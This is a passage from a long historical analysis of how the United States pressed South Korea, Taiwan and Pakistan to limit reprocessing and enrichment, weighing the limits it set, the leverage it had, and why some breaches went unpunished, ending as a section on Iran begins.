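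Seoul's best argument was that Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from France without American objection and had not yet ratified the treaty. The ambassador to Seoul, Richard Sneider, answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the militarised border with North Korea. American officials also pointed out that Japan had a far bigger nuclear industry and had made its plans years before. These differences were real, but they meant the ban was a rule for South Korea rather than a general rule about reprocessing. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to the Japanese plant, then agreed to let it run for a two-year trial. Even a clear limit is harder to defend as a natural stopping place when it applies only to some allies.

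### Money for a reactor

Before confronting Park, American officials interpreted the existing nuclear agreement with South Korea as giving Washington a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors, and Seoul accepted that interpretation. The French plant would therefore have had little fuel it could lawfully reprocess.

The main threat was the loss of a loan for Kori 2, South Korea's second American power reactor. The loan was to come from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender that helps foreigners buy American goods. A State Department cable reported that two members of Congress who were worried about reprocessing had agreed to postpone hearings on the loan, and that the licence for the first shipment of American fuel to an earlier reactor was also raising questions. Sneider could therefore warn Seoul that Congress would refuse the money if the French deal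 went ahead. The threat was easier to believe because it did not depend on whether Ford or Kissinger was willing to punish an ally.

The loan mattered because South Korea was running short of energy. Its industry was growing fast, and imports had risen from less than a tenth of its energy supply to more than half by the early 1970s. Nuclear power could ease the shortage, but the most suitable reactors were American and used enriched fuel that came mostly from the United States. Lanoszka thinks Seoul worried more about the danger to its young nuclear industry than about general economic sanctions. Withholding the reactor loan was also a reasonably suitable penalty, because it would not weaken the defence of the border.

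In return, the United States offered to support talks on a reprocessing plant that several countries in the region would share, if Japan and others agreed that it made commercial sense. Sneider also promised more nuclear cooperation. The shared plant was a weak inducement because, according to a Korean official, Tokyo had already lost some interest. The military reassurance was more valuable. Ford had told Park in November 1974 that American troops would stay, and Kissinger later advised against even planning changes to the forces in Korea, for fear of sending the wrong signal to Seoul and Pyongyang.

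### How the contract fell

The pressure did not work at first. On 8 September 1975 the acting foreign minister, Lho Shin-yong, told Sneider that South Korea could not cancel without losing its credibility with France. He refused again later that autumn, adding that he expected Washington to find a way to work with his country anyway. Habib and Lord suspected the refusal was partly a bluff and recommended pushing harder. Kissinger agreed on 2 December, while travelling in China with Ford.

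Sneider then widened the threat. According to a cable summary from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, he had warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications" by 10 December. In one conversation he asked whether South Korea was prepared to jeopardise its access to American technology and finance, as well as a partnership that extended to "broad political and security areas". By mid-January he was reporting progress. The Korea Times (2008) recounts that Seoul stopped insisting on its research needs and announced that it was postponing the French plant indefinitely. On 26 January 1976 Seoul signed the agreement to buy a Canadian power reactor.

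Calling the plant postponed rather than cancelled let Park avoid admitting that he had given in, though he had in effect lost it. National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) describes the outcome as a climbdown by leaders who never admitted any military purpose. A practical advantage of attaching the threat to a purchase was that they did not have to. If Washington had demanded a confession and an end to the weapons programme, Park would have had to choose between lying again and humiliating himself.

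France and Canada made it easier for the United States to get South Korea to give up the reprocessing plant. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, had told the Americans that there was not much money in reprocessing plants and that Paris would not object to losing the sale if someone covered the French company's costs. Kissinger took care not to look like a commercial rival, and the State Department explained in a cable that French companies were still welcome to compete for South Korean orders for reactors and fuel fabrication. Canada could withhold a reactor sale, and it had a strong motive to be strict because India had used a Canadian-supplied reactor for its 1974 explosion. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, stress that the affair was never solely between Seoul and Washington. Kissinger later agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies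 had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

This cooperation limits how much of the outcome can be credited to leverage. Park's dependence on the United States gave him a reason to comply, but even if he had refused, he would have struggled to buy a plant that the seller no longer wanted to deliver.

### Did Washington threaten to leave?

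Historians disagree about whether the United States put its alliance with South Korea at stake. Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* holds that it threatened to break the alliance, which would make South Korea a good example of Gerzhoy's bargain of threat and promise. According to the journalist Don Oberdorfer, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned his South Korean counterpart of a review of the whole relationship in May 1976, some months after Seoul had put off the French plant.

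Lanoszka finds no document in which an American official clearly threatens to end the alliance. Reports of such threats rest mostly on interviews from decades later, and a "review" could mean many things. He gives more weight to a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, whom Sneider told that he had orders to warn Park that the Americans would cut off all economic assistance and withdraw their nuclear weapons from Korea. Both threats were severe, but neither meant abandoning South Korea to an invasion. Lanoszka thinks a threat to end the alliance would not have been believable anyway, because ending it would have caused turmoil across East Asia.

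The distinction also matters for small breaches. Washington could withhold a loan first, then economic aid, and then withdraw the nuclear weapons stationed in South Korea. If its only threat had been to end the alliance, Park could have gambled that it would never carry out that threat over a training laboratory.

### What the ban left out

The demand to cancel the French plant was precise and easy to verify, but the plant was only one route to plutonium, and the demand covered little else. It did not restrict the physicists designing a weapon, whose work outsiders could not see, or the missile programme.

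Park seems to have used the gap. In November 1976 Jimmy Carter won the presidency after promising to withdraw all American ground troops from Korea. That same month Park told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry in full but "without making much noise", according to a historian whom Lanoszka cites. In December his government set up an institute to research reprocessing and fuel fabrication. A CIA report of June 1978 described nuclear researchers who deferred to American wishes but thought some work should continue to keep the option of a bomb open.

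Carter proposed telling Park that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka calls this threat vacuous, since Carter was already planning to withdraw the troops that South Koreans saw as the core of that relationship. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal. Historians still don't know how much weapons work, if any, went on in those years, so South Korea's case supports only the modest claim that Washington stopped a particular plant quickly and completely but had much less control over scientists' small-scale work afterwards.

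### Taiwan's research reactor

Taiwan's interest in a bomb followed China's first nuclear test in 1964. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, the defence ministry proposed a plan for producing plutonium in 1967, and the physicist Ta-you Wu, a scientific adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, helped block it. The government nevertheless kept acquiring the equipment. In April 1973, a 40-megawatt Canadian research reactor began running at Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research. It was the same model India used for its 1974 explosion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The reactor could produce at least ten kilograms of plutonium a year, and the institute also built a small reprocessing laboratory.

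At first the Americans dealt with Taiwan much as they would later deal with South Korea. Taipei had signed a contract with a West German firm, UHDE, for a reprocessing plant. In 1973 Washington raised objections with both governments, Bonn pressed the firm, and the sale collapsed. Washington could not stop work at Taiwan's own laboratory this way, because there was no foreign supplier to ask to cancel it. The laboratory also used ordinary scientific equipment, which made it hard to tell permitted research from preparation for a bomb. By late 1974 CIA analysts believed that Taiwan was clearly keeping a weapons option in mind and could build a device in about five years.

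In 1976 the Ford administration formally protested to Taipei. Kissinger expected Taipei to repeat its promises, and he told his ambassador not to express satisfaction with them, so that nobody would think the matter closed. In September Taiwan's leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, pledged that Taiwan would not develop reprocessing facilities, as The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) recounts. The cabinet also publicly declared that it did not intend to make nuclear weapons or acquire reprocessing technology, according to the Taipei Times (2007).

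Kissinger's suspicion proved correct. In 1977 IAEA inspectors detected an attempt to use spent fuel from the research reactor outside the facility, in breach of the rules on inspected material. Investigators also found openings in the reactor that the inspection arrangements did not cover. The Carter administration wanted much more than another pledge. It wanted Taiwan to place all its nuclear facilities and materials under the bilateral agreement with the United States, stop work on the fuel cycle, and transfer its plutonium to America. Taipei gave in, and in April Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported that it had closed a heavy-water reactor project and a "hot laboratory", where technicians handle highly radioactive material behind shielding.

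A year later the Americans discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme in Taiwan and got it shut down by the end of the summer of 1978. The ban on reprocessing had not covered enrichment, though the broader terms of 1977 should have. The embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons "option open", according to the National Security Archive. Chiang complained that the United States treated Taiwan in a way few other countries would tolerate.

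Taiwan resumed work towards reprocessing in the 1980s. Its scientists experimented with plutonium separation early in the decade, and the institute began building a new hot-cell facility, a set of shielded rooms where they could practise reprocessing. The institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been working with American intelligence. The CIA brought him out of Taiwan, and he revealed the scope of the work. The United States and the IAEA had the facility closed. The United States also threatened to stop shipments of the heavy water that the research reactor needed to run, and Taiwan shut the reactor down in 1988.

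### What each round cost Taipei

| Year | What the Americans or inspectors found | What Taiwan gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | A contract for a West German reprocessing plant | The plant |
| 1976 | Continued work related to reprocessing | A public promise not to reprocess or build weapons |
| 1977 | An attempt to use spent fuel outside the reactor site; uninspected openings in the reactor | The hot laboratory, a heavy-water reactor project, its plutonium and its fuel-cycle work |
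| 1978 | A secret enrichment programme | The programme |
| 1988 | A new facility for separating plutonium | The facility and the research reactor |

In most of these disputes, Taiwan lost little more than what it was not supposed to have in the first place. A penalty that only takes away the forbidden item is too weak to deter, because some breaches go unnoticed. Taiwan also risked worse, including the loss of American fuel and goodwill, but it had some reason to expect from past disputes that it could settle each new one by making another promise and closing a laboratory.

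Taiwan did lose more with each round. Its promise in 1976 took away little except some freedom of manoeuvre. In 1977 it lost plutonium and equipment, and by 1988 it had lost the reactor on which the effort depended. American officials considered each discovery in light of earlier ones, and each settlement left Taiwan with less to work with and gave Washington more ways to monitor it. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that the United States sought to ship the reactor's spent fuel to America for safekeeping, and that joint research on permitted subjects helped it monitor Taiwanese scientists. The institute considers these constraints essential to stopping the renewed attempt in the late 1980s.

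Washington was willing to confront Taiwan over small breaches. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* describes secret confrontations in 1976, 1977 and 1978 over activity that amounted to research, not an arsenal. So the main weakness was that Taiwan had a fair chance of hiding small breaches and usually faced a light penalty when caught.

Comparing the German plant with the home laboratory is more telling than comparing the two countries, because the patron, the client and the purpose were all the same. Pressure ended the large purchase in 1973, while the small-scale work went on for another fifteen years. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a reprocessing plant bought abroad, unlike a laboratory built at home, has a seller with its own reasons to back out. Taiwan's case shows that small steps can survive pressure that stops a big one, but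 not how much of this is due to their size and how much to secrecy.

### How much did coercion achieve?

Lanoszka thinks scholars give American pressure too much credit in both cases. He argues that South Korea was an easy target because its programme was young and depended on foreign suppliers, and that both countries returned to suspicious activity after they had supposedly given way. He also doubts that other governments learned from Washington's success what would happen if they tried the same thing, because Washington worked quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. This challenges Miller, who treats the two cases as early evidence of American resolve that later deterred others.

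He and Miller also disagree about why Taiwan kept going. In June 1976 Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without accepting full inspection, but it took effect only in August 1977. Miller argues that Taiwanese officials kept going because until then they could not tell how far Washington would go, and that they stopped once they knew. Lanoszka objects that the Americans uncovered the secret enrichment programme within a year of that, and more plutonium work a decade later. He gives more credit to the intelligence that found the programmes than to the threat of sanctions.

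The enrichment discovery weakens Miller's account but may not refute it. A programme that came to light in 1978 could have started before the penalties were clear, and its scientists may not have stopped in time. The revival in the 1980s is harder for him to explain. By then Taipei knew what Washington was prepared to do, but it had also lost its defence treaty with the United States when Carter recognised the government in Beijing. Lanoszka suggests that Taiwanese leaders felt they had little left to lose, which would mean that the United States had given up some of its leverage for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

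One reply to Lanoszka is that neither country built a bomb. Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, calls the campaign against Taiwan a success, though he also thinks it showed how hard it is to impose such limits even on a friendly, dependent state. A programme is easier to stop early, but Washington deserves some credit for acting then. It opposed the French plant before it was built largely for that reason.

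It is also hard to compare the importance of intelligence and sanctions, because a threat needs both detection and punishment. The Americans learned from Chang's evidence what Taiwan was building, and Taiwan's need for heavy water gave them a way to make it close the reactor.

Lanoszka concedes that South Korea was vulnerable to American pressure and that, without that pressure, it might not have stopped its programme when and how it did. But he doubts the value of threatening an ally's security. Korda (2018) reaches a compatible conclusion in *The only choice is both choices*, arguing from West Germany and South Korea that a patron who relies only on threats, or only on reassurance, encourages the ally to keep a secret nuclear option alive under the patron's protection. Ford combined the two, and South Korea gave up the French plant. Carter's plan to withdraw troops removed much of the reassurance,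 and Park's government began looking for quieter ways to proceed.

### Less than a gram

In August 2004, long after Park's death, South Korea disclosed a much smaller breach. While preparing the fuller declaration required under the IAEA's stricter, voluntary rules, the government told the agency about experiments it should have reported earlier. Its scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982. In 2000, others had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of around 10 percent, with a peak of 77 percent.

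The amounts were tiny. The plutonium was less than 1/11,000 of a significant quantity, and the uranium was about 1/125,000. But the techniques were the ones the agency exists to monitor, and one experiment had gone undeclared for more than twenty years.

In November 2004 the IAEA's board neither declared South Korea in non-compliance nor reported it to the United Nations Security Council, though it could have done both. The board called South Korea's failure to report its scientists' work a matter of serious concern, but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign of continuing work, and welcomed the country's cooperation. The work led to some embarrassment for South Korea and a round of extra inspections.

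This roughly fits the argument about small violations, since the board had a severe penalty available but the breach seemed too small for it. There were other reasons for leniency too. South Korea had come forward itself, and a harsh response would have discouraged other governments from disclosing their old experiments. It was also a close American ally with a large, inspected civilian industry and, by 2004, no recent record of seeking a bomb. The board might have treated a hostile state with the same 0.7 grams more harshly. Lanoszka treats the later safeguards violations as a sign that nuclear misbehaviour did not end with Park, but they could equally have been the work of curious scientists. Experiments on this scale are very weak evidence of what a government intends.

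### American policy in 2026

The United States has since moved from refusing South Korean reprocessing and enrichment towards allowing them with conditions. Under the nuclear cooperation agreement that took effect in 2015, South Korea needs American consent to reprocess fuel covered by the agreement or to enrich uranium supplied under it. Any enrichment the two governments approve must stay below 20 percent.

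The United States went further in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet issued after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae-myung, it backed a process that would lead to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, within the terms of the 2015 agreement and American law. That was the American position going into 2026. The fact sheet did not by itself authorise anyone to build or run a plant.

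Korda had warned in 2018 that Washington was losing influence over its allies' nuclear choices because they trusted and depended on American protection less. South Korea now builds power reactors at home and sells them abroad, so the threat that Sneider made over the Kori 2 loan would have little effect today. If the new policy leads to an enrichment plant, the two governments will have to agree on how much uranium it may enrich, to what level and under whose inspection. The Ford administration never had to settle such questions with Park because it refused him a reprocessing plant.

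## Pakistan, 1982–1990: the five percent enrichment limit

In September 1984 President Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, against enriching uranium above 5 percent. The United States had tried to ban reprocessing outright in South Korea and Taiwan, but in Pakistan it set a limit on enrichment. Less than two years after the warning, American officials knew that Pakistan had made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but the United States kept supplying aid and weapons until 1990.

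The threat may have failed because compliance was a matter of degree, but Washington may instead have let the breach pass because it needed Pakistan's help too much to punish it for anything. In the same years, the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to the guerrillas fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

### What each side needed

Pakistan wanted a bomb mainly because of India. By 1979 its enrichment programme had triggered a cutoff of US aid under the Symington Amendment, but the work continued. That June the State Department decided it had "reached a dead end", according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. It ruled out harsher measures, partly because it worried about Pakistan's stability, and concentrated on preventing a test.

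Six months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being and strengthen Pakistan. That same month Zia urged the American ambassador to ignore the nuclear programme, as Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* recounts.

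The Reagan administration then offered a package of military and economic aid, worth $3.2 billion according to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988), and agreed to sell Pakistan F-16 fighter-bombers. Congress waived the Symington Amendment for five years to allow the aid, but required the aid to stop if Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon. A second programme, for 1988 to 1993, was worth $4 billion. By then only Israel and Egypt received more American aid.

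The State Department hoped that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. Secretary of State George Shultz (1982), in *How Do We Make Use of the Zia Visit*, told Reagan that this might not work, because fear of India was behind much of the programme and the United States was unwilling to guarantee Pakistan's security against India. Washington could offer Zia aircraft and money, but not the kind of protection it gave South Korea.

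### The limits of December 1982

In the spring of 1982, American intelligence found Pakistani agents trying to buy metal hemispheres and other parts for a nuclear device. Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in July. Walters reported in *My Final Meeting with President Zia* that Zia accepted the intelligence as accurate but denied that Pakistan was involved, and promised that it would not make a nuclear explosive of any kind. Walters thought that Zia either did not know the facts or was the "most superb and patriotic liar" he had ever met. Pakistani agents continued buying parts after the meeting.

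Zia had also promised not to "embarrass" the United States on the nuclear issue while it was giving him aid. According to Shultz, both governments took this to rule out a test, but they left it ambiguous how the promise applied to anything short of one.

Before Zia's visit to Washington that December, Shultz gave Reagan three ways to threaten him. Reagan could say that he would end the aid himself if the weapons work continued. He could say that Congress would end it and he could not stop it. Or he could say that the work would seriously jeopardise the relationship, which left his response open. Supporters of the bluntest version thought only a plain choice between aid and the bomb might restrain Zia. The intelligence agencies believed, on balance, that he would choose the bomb, in which case the United States would lose his help in Afghanistan and whatever influence it still had over the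 programme. Critics of the vaguest version thought it would convince Zia that the Americans were not serious. Shultz did not expect any of the three to end the programme completely.

Reagan raised the matter on 7 December, in a private talk of about twenty minutes. The two presidents then joined their advisers for an hour on Afghanistan, aid, the Middle East and narcotics, according to the official record in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Pakistan Reagan/Zia Meeting (WH) 12/07/1982*. What Reagan had asked for in private appears in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program and US Security Assistance* (1986), a memorandum by the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman. In May 1984 American officials had given Pakistan's foreign minister a paper that repeated Reagan's points. The United States would be obliged to end security assistance if Pakistan did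 any of the following:

- assembled or tested a nuclear device
- transferred the technology for such a device
- violated international safeguards, the rules under which the IAEA inspects nuclear sites
- reprocessed spent fuel outside those safeguards

Shultz's list of November 1982 had been stricter. He also wanted Reagan to warn Zia against buying components and developing a device. Pakistan was already doing both, so a limit on either would have required Washington to act almost immediately. Whatever the reason for the change, the 1984 wording let Zia acquire every part of a bomb as long as he did not assemble it.

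### A number in a letter

None of these limits covered enrichment, which was Pakistan's main route to a bomb. By the summer of 1984, intelligence reports indicated that Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta would eventually allow it to stockpile weapons, and American officials feared that India might attack the plant first. Zia had recently told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 percent, and the administration wanted that promise in writing.

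A country can remove most of the uranium-238 from natural uranium without exceeding a 5 percent enrichment limit. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of this heavier isotope for each atom of uranium-235. Enrichment to 5 percent reduces this to 19, and enrichment to 90 percent leaves only one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. A country that had already reached 5 percent would therefore have much less enrichment left to do if it later abandoned the limit.

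*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes the argument in Washington over what to threaten. The Pentagon wanted Reagan to write that a breach would have the "gravest impact", while Adelman's agency wanted him to write that aid would end. Adelman warned Reagan that vague wording might lead Zia to expect aid to continue even if he began stockpiling weapons. He argued that Congress would then cut off aid, and the United States would lose the strategic relationship that the vague wording was meant to protect.

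In his letter of 12 September, Reagan thanked Zia for the assurance about 5 percent. He wrote that going higher would have the same significance as unsafeguarded reprocessing and "the same implications for our security program and relationship", but he did not write that he would cut off aid. Zia could have inferred that only by reading the letter together with the paper of May 1984, which listed unsafeguarded reprocessing among the acts that would end aid. Hinton's draft talking points for delivering the letter did not mention penalties, and they included an assurance that the United States remained fully committed to supporting Pakistan.

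Zia replied on 7 November, in a letter congratulating Reagan on his re-election. He wrote that Pakistan had no intention of making or exploding a nuclear device and that its enrichment facilities were for research and fuel. He did not mention the 5 percent limit. He also had misgivings about "unilateral gestures", since India had rejected his proposals for mutual inspections.

The White House staff found this disappointing. Officials considered a tougher reply and a delay in supplying Sidewinder missiles for Pakistan's F-16s. The delay would have been a small penalty that left the rest of the aid intact. Michael Armacost, a senior State Department official, thought Zia's earlier promise left Washington in a good position. By then, White House officials were recording the figure as 3 percent. In March 1985 the administration notified Congress that it planned to supply 500 Sidewinders.

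The courts sent Pakistan a similar signal. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested a Pakistani, Nazir Ahmed Vaid, for trying to smuggle krytrons, electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, out of the United States. After a plea bargain, the United States only deported him. Arch Turrentine, who worked for Adelman, concluded that the case had given the Pakistanis the false impression that Washington was "rather relaxed" about their weapons programme.

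### Far past five percent

Adelman reported in his June 1986 memorandum to the White House that Zia had broken the pledge. Pakistan had produced enough highly enriched uranium for one or more nuclear devices. When American officials confronted Zia with the evidence, he denied it, and production continued. According to a leak to the American press later that year, the enrichment level was 93.5 percent.

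Adelman proposed that Reagan halt all action on military sales while officials reviewed the matter, with a deadline of 30 September. He expected Zia to stop, partly because Zia could keep the bomb-grade uranium he already had. But even Adelman, the official who pressed hardest for a firm line, assumed that the United States would not want to carry out the full threat of ending aid altogether, since this would damage its interests in Afghanistan. If Zia refused, Reagan might have to reverse himself.

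The administration did not adopt the proposal. When Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited in July, American officials stressed the need for restraint, and he told reporters that Pakistan was committed to staying under 5 percent. The following year the ambassador-at-large for non-proliferation, Richard Kennedy, suggested making a sale of early-warning aircraft conditional on nuclear restraint, but other officials opposed that as well.

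### A yearly yes or no

In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others in Congress tried to make aid conditional on the president certifying that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. The White House and its allies won a weaker version, the Pressler Amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler. Under it, aid would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one.

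The amendment posed a yes-or-no question about a gradual build-up of material, parts and skill, and attached an automatic penalty to one answer. This should have kept a president from deciding that a given year's step was too small to punish, but the president also answered the question and had some freedom to interpret it.

Adelman pointed out that the administration had defined possession to include having all the elements needed to assemble a device quickly. Since Pakistan now had the uranium, he did not see how his agency could support another certificate. But a month later the State Department concluded, in its briefing book for Junejo's visit, that Pakistan did not possess a device. The book also included an intelligence finding that Kahuta, at full capacity, could produce enough material for several devices a year. The other half of the certificate, about reducing the risk, was a matter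 of judgement from the start.

Reagan certified in the autumn of 1986. Early in 1987 Zia said Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. In July customs officials arrested Arshad Pervez for trying to buy supplies for Kahuta, and the administration said it was too early to conclude he had official support. Reagan certified again that year, after a court convicted Pervez.

The main reason was that refusing to certify would have stopped the aid on which the Afghan operation relied. According to the Wilson Center, officials feared that they could not certify if the Pakistanis told them the truth about the programme. Zia had little reason to tell them. Shultz had suggested in 1982 that Zia might think he was doing Washington a favour by never acknowledging a bomb. American dependence on Pakistan therefore made punishment unlikely and also gave Washington, which was supposed to detect any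 breach, a reason not to find one officially.

Congress showed its impatience by letting the Symington waiver expire. MERIP describes a six-week cutoff of aid in the winter of 1987–88, while the Wilson Center describes a temporary halt only to new commitments. Reagan had asked for a new six-year waiver, but Congress gave him two and a half years, so the question would come up again in 1990.

President George H. W. Bush continued to certify until October 1990, when he concluded that Pakistan had developed a nuclear bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989.

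### Which limits held

Altman and Miller's four weaknesses affected Reagan's limits to very different degrees.

| Limit | Main weaknesses | Outcome by October 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Incomplete, because a country can build a bomb without testing it | Held |
| No assembled device | Hard to verify; incomplete, because Pakistan could keep finished parts separate | Unclear |
| No transfer of weapons technology | Hard to verify; imprecise about enrichment equipment | Probably broken in secret |
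| No safeguards violation | Imprecise about minor breaches; incomplete, because Kahuta was not under inspection | Unclear |
| No unsafeguarded reprocessing | Incomplete, because it allowed enrichment | No known breach |
| No enrichment above 5 percent | Arbitrary; hard for inspectors to verify | Broken by 1986 |

Pakistan first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998. The limit on testing was easy to check, and Congress had written the penalty into law. Pakistan also gave up little by obeying it. American analysts believed that China had helped with the weapon's design, and in 1985 Department of Energy experts reportedly thought that Pakistan could have high confidence in its technology without a nuclear test. Glenn told Pakistan's atomic energy chief in 1984 that Pakistan was doing what Israel had done, developing weapons but stopping short of a test. If a test would have added little, Zia's restraint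 is weak evidence of how much the threatened penalty mattered.

The same problem affects the limit on reprocessing. Pakistan's reactors were under international inspection, which left it little fuel to reprocess in secret, and enrichment gave it another way to get a bomb. The limits that held were yes-or-no limits, but they were also limits Pakistan could respect without giving up its weapons programme.

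The limit on transfers was also a yes-or-no limit, and it worked poorly. The network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Its dealings with Iran began in the late 1980s. Pakistan could have argued that centrifuges are not technology for a nuclear device, or that Khan was not acting for the state, but it did not have to at the time because the trade was secret.

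The 5 percent limit was precise, and American intelligence discovered the breach even though inspectors had no access to Kahuta. The limit's obvious weakness was that it was arbitrary, which could explain why Washington might ignore enrichment to 6 percent. But by 1986 Pakistan had enriched uranium to bomb grade (90 percent), and the arbitrariness of the limit can't by itself explain why Washington tolerated such a large violation.

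Zia's promise not to embarrass the Americans seems to have been the limit that mattered most in practice. In the spring of 1987 Assistant Secretary of State Richard Murphy warned that Zia was approaching a threshold he could not cross "without blatantly violating" that promise. By then Pakistan had been breaching the 5 percent limit for at least a year. The administration could keep intelligence about enrichment largely secret, whereas a nuclear test would have been public and undeniable.

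### Who depended on whom

A supplier has to find its own threat worth carrying out. In the same simplified terms as the earlier deterrence condition, it will punish a breach if:

(chance that punishment works × value of stopping the breach) + value of being believed next time > cost of punishing to the supplier

When compliance is a matter of degree, a small breach makes the left side smaller because there is less to stop. The supplier's dependence makes the right side larger. Either effect can prevent punishment, and both can occur at once.

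Pakistan's breach of the limit was large, so there was a great deal to stop. But American officials doubted whether cutting off aid would stop it, and they were fairly sure that a cutoff would badly damage other American interests. In September 1985 the CIA judged that Zia would respond by reducing his support for the Afghan resistance and speeding up the nuclear work, and that a cutoff might even bring him down. Shultz had also worried that a rupture would undermine Reagan's policy of strong support for friends. Adelman disagreed about how Zia would react, but he too valued the Afghan operation.

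The timing fits this explanation. The United States applied the Symington sanctions in 1979, waived them while it needed Pakistan against the Soviet Union, and stopped certifying after the Soviet army left Afghanistan. In between, it was also lenient about yes-or-no questions. Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, although Adelman thought the administration's own definition made this hard to defend. If the numerical limit had been the main problem, the Pressler Amendment should have helped much sooner, because it replaced the number with a yes-or-no question.

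The State Department had rejected a hard line in June 1979, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the war cannot explain all of its caution. That year's sanctions also concerned Pakistan's enrichment programme as a whole, which made them closer to a yes-or-no rule than the later 5 percent limit. Pakistan may also have made real technical progress by October 1990, in which case Bush's decision would reflect that progress as well as the end of Washington's need for Pakistan's help.

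The 1980s were a poor test of Miller's view that sanctions could still stop Pakistan's programme, because Washington had suspended them. They were an equally poor test of small punishments for small breaches, because the administration considered delaying missiles in 1984, freezing military sales in 1986 and attaching conditions to aircraft in 1987, but did none of these.

The available evidence suggests that American dependence on Pakistan explains more of the failure than the graded limit does. The limit probably contributed a little, because breaching it produced no single public event to which the administration had to respond.

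Several kinds of record could test this judgement:

- **The first breach.** Officials may have seen Pakistan go slightly above 5 percent and dismissed it as trivial before they saw bomb-grade uranium. If they did, the graded limit deserves more of the blame. If the first reports were already of bomb-grade material, it deserves less.
- **Plans for a test.** In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told a senator that Washington would "in all probability" cut off aid after a test. That same year Lewis Dunn, who was about to join Adelman's agency, recommended a "muted" response. If later plans show that the White House meant to ask Congress to restore the aid, then even the clearest breach might have gone largely unpunished during the war.
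- **Intelligence from 1989 and 1990.** If the assessment of Pakistan's bomb barely changed between Bush's last certificate and his refusal, the end of the Soviet occupation is the likelier cause. New evidence of finished weapon parts would point the other way.
- **Pakistani records.** Shultz thought Zia might believe that Reagan would never make him choose and would rescue him from Congress. Zia's private discussions could show whether he was counting on that or thought that the Americans would not care about a percentage.

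After 2001 Washington needed Pakistan again, against al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and the Bush administration asked Congress for a five-year, $3 billion aid package. The Congressional Research Service reported that some members of Congress and analysts feared this dependence would once more keep the United States from confronting Pakistan over nuclear matters, including Khan's sales. Those sales were not a matter of degree, so the concern was about dependence alone. Iran would be the reverse comparison, since it later faced numerical limits from a United States that did not need its help.

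## Iran, 2003–2026: limits set in numbers

In 2015 Iran agreed to written limits on how much uranium it could enrich, to what level and with how many centrifuges, and it let international inspectors check them. Most of the limits were matters of degree, and at the plants Iran had declared, inspectors could detect a breach of one percent. Iran kept within the main limits for three and a half years, with two tiny exceptions. It began to break them in steps it announced beforehand, fourteen months after the United States had left the agreement and returned to sanctions even though Iran had largely complied.

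### Oil buyers and banks

The United States was freer to punish Iran than it had been to punish Pakistan, but it had little of its own to withhold. It and Iran had broken off relations in 1980, and American companies had done almost no business there since the 1990s. Iran looked like one of the insulated regimes that, according to Miller, sanctions fail to stop.

Iran did need customers for its oil and banks to handle the payments, and those customers and banks depended on the United States. Under a law that President Barack Obama signed at the end of 2011, a foreign bank that did certain business with Iran's central bank could lose its access to the American financial system. A bank in Seoul needed dollars more than it needed Iranian customers. A government could win an exemption for its banks by significantly reducing its purchases of Iranian oil, but it had to qualify again every 180 days.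 The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013.

Washington could adjust this pressure by asking for another cut in purchases or by releasing some of Iran's frozen money. But it needed other governments to cooperate, and a buyer willing to route its payments around American banks could ignore the pressure.

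### The retreat from zero

Iran's enrichment programme became public in 2002, when an opposition group revealed a secret site at Natanz. Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment in 2003, and again on firmer terms in 2004. In 2005 Iranian negotiators offered to begin with a plant limited to about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes. The Bush administration wanted no enrichment at all, and the Europeans did not accept the offer.

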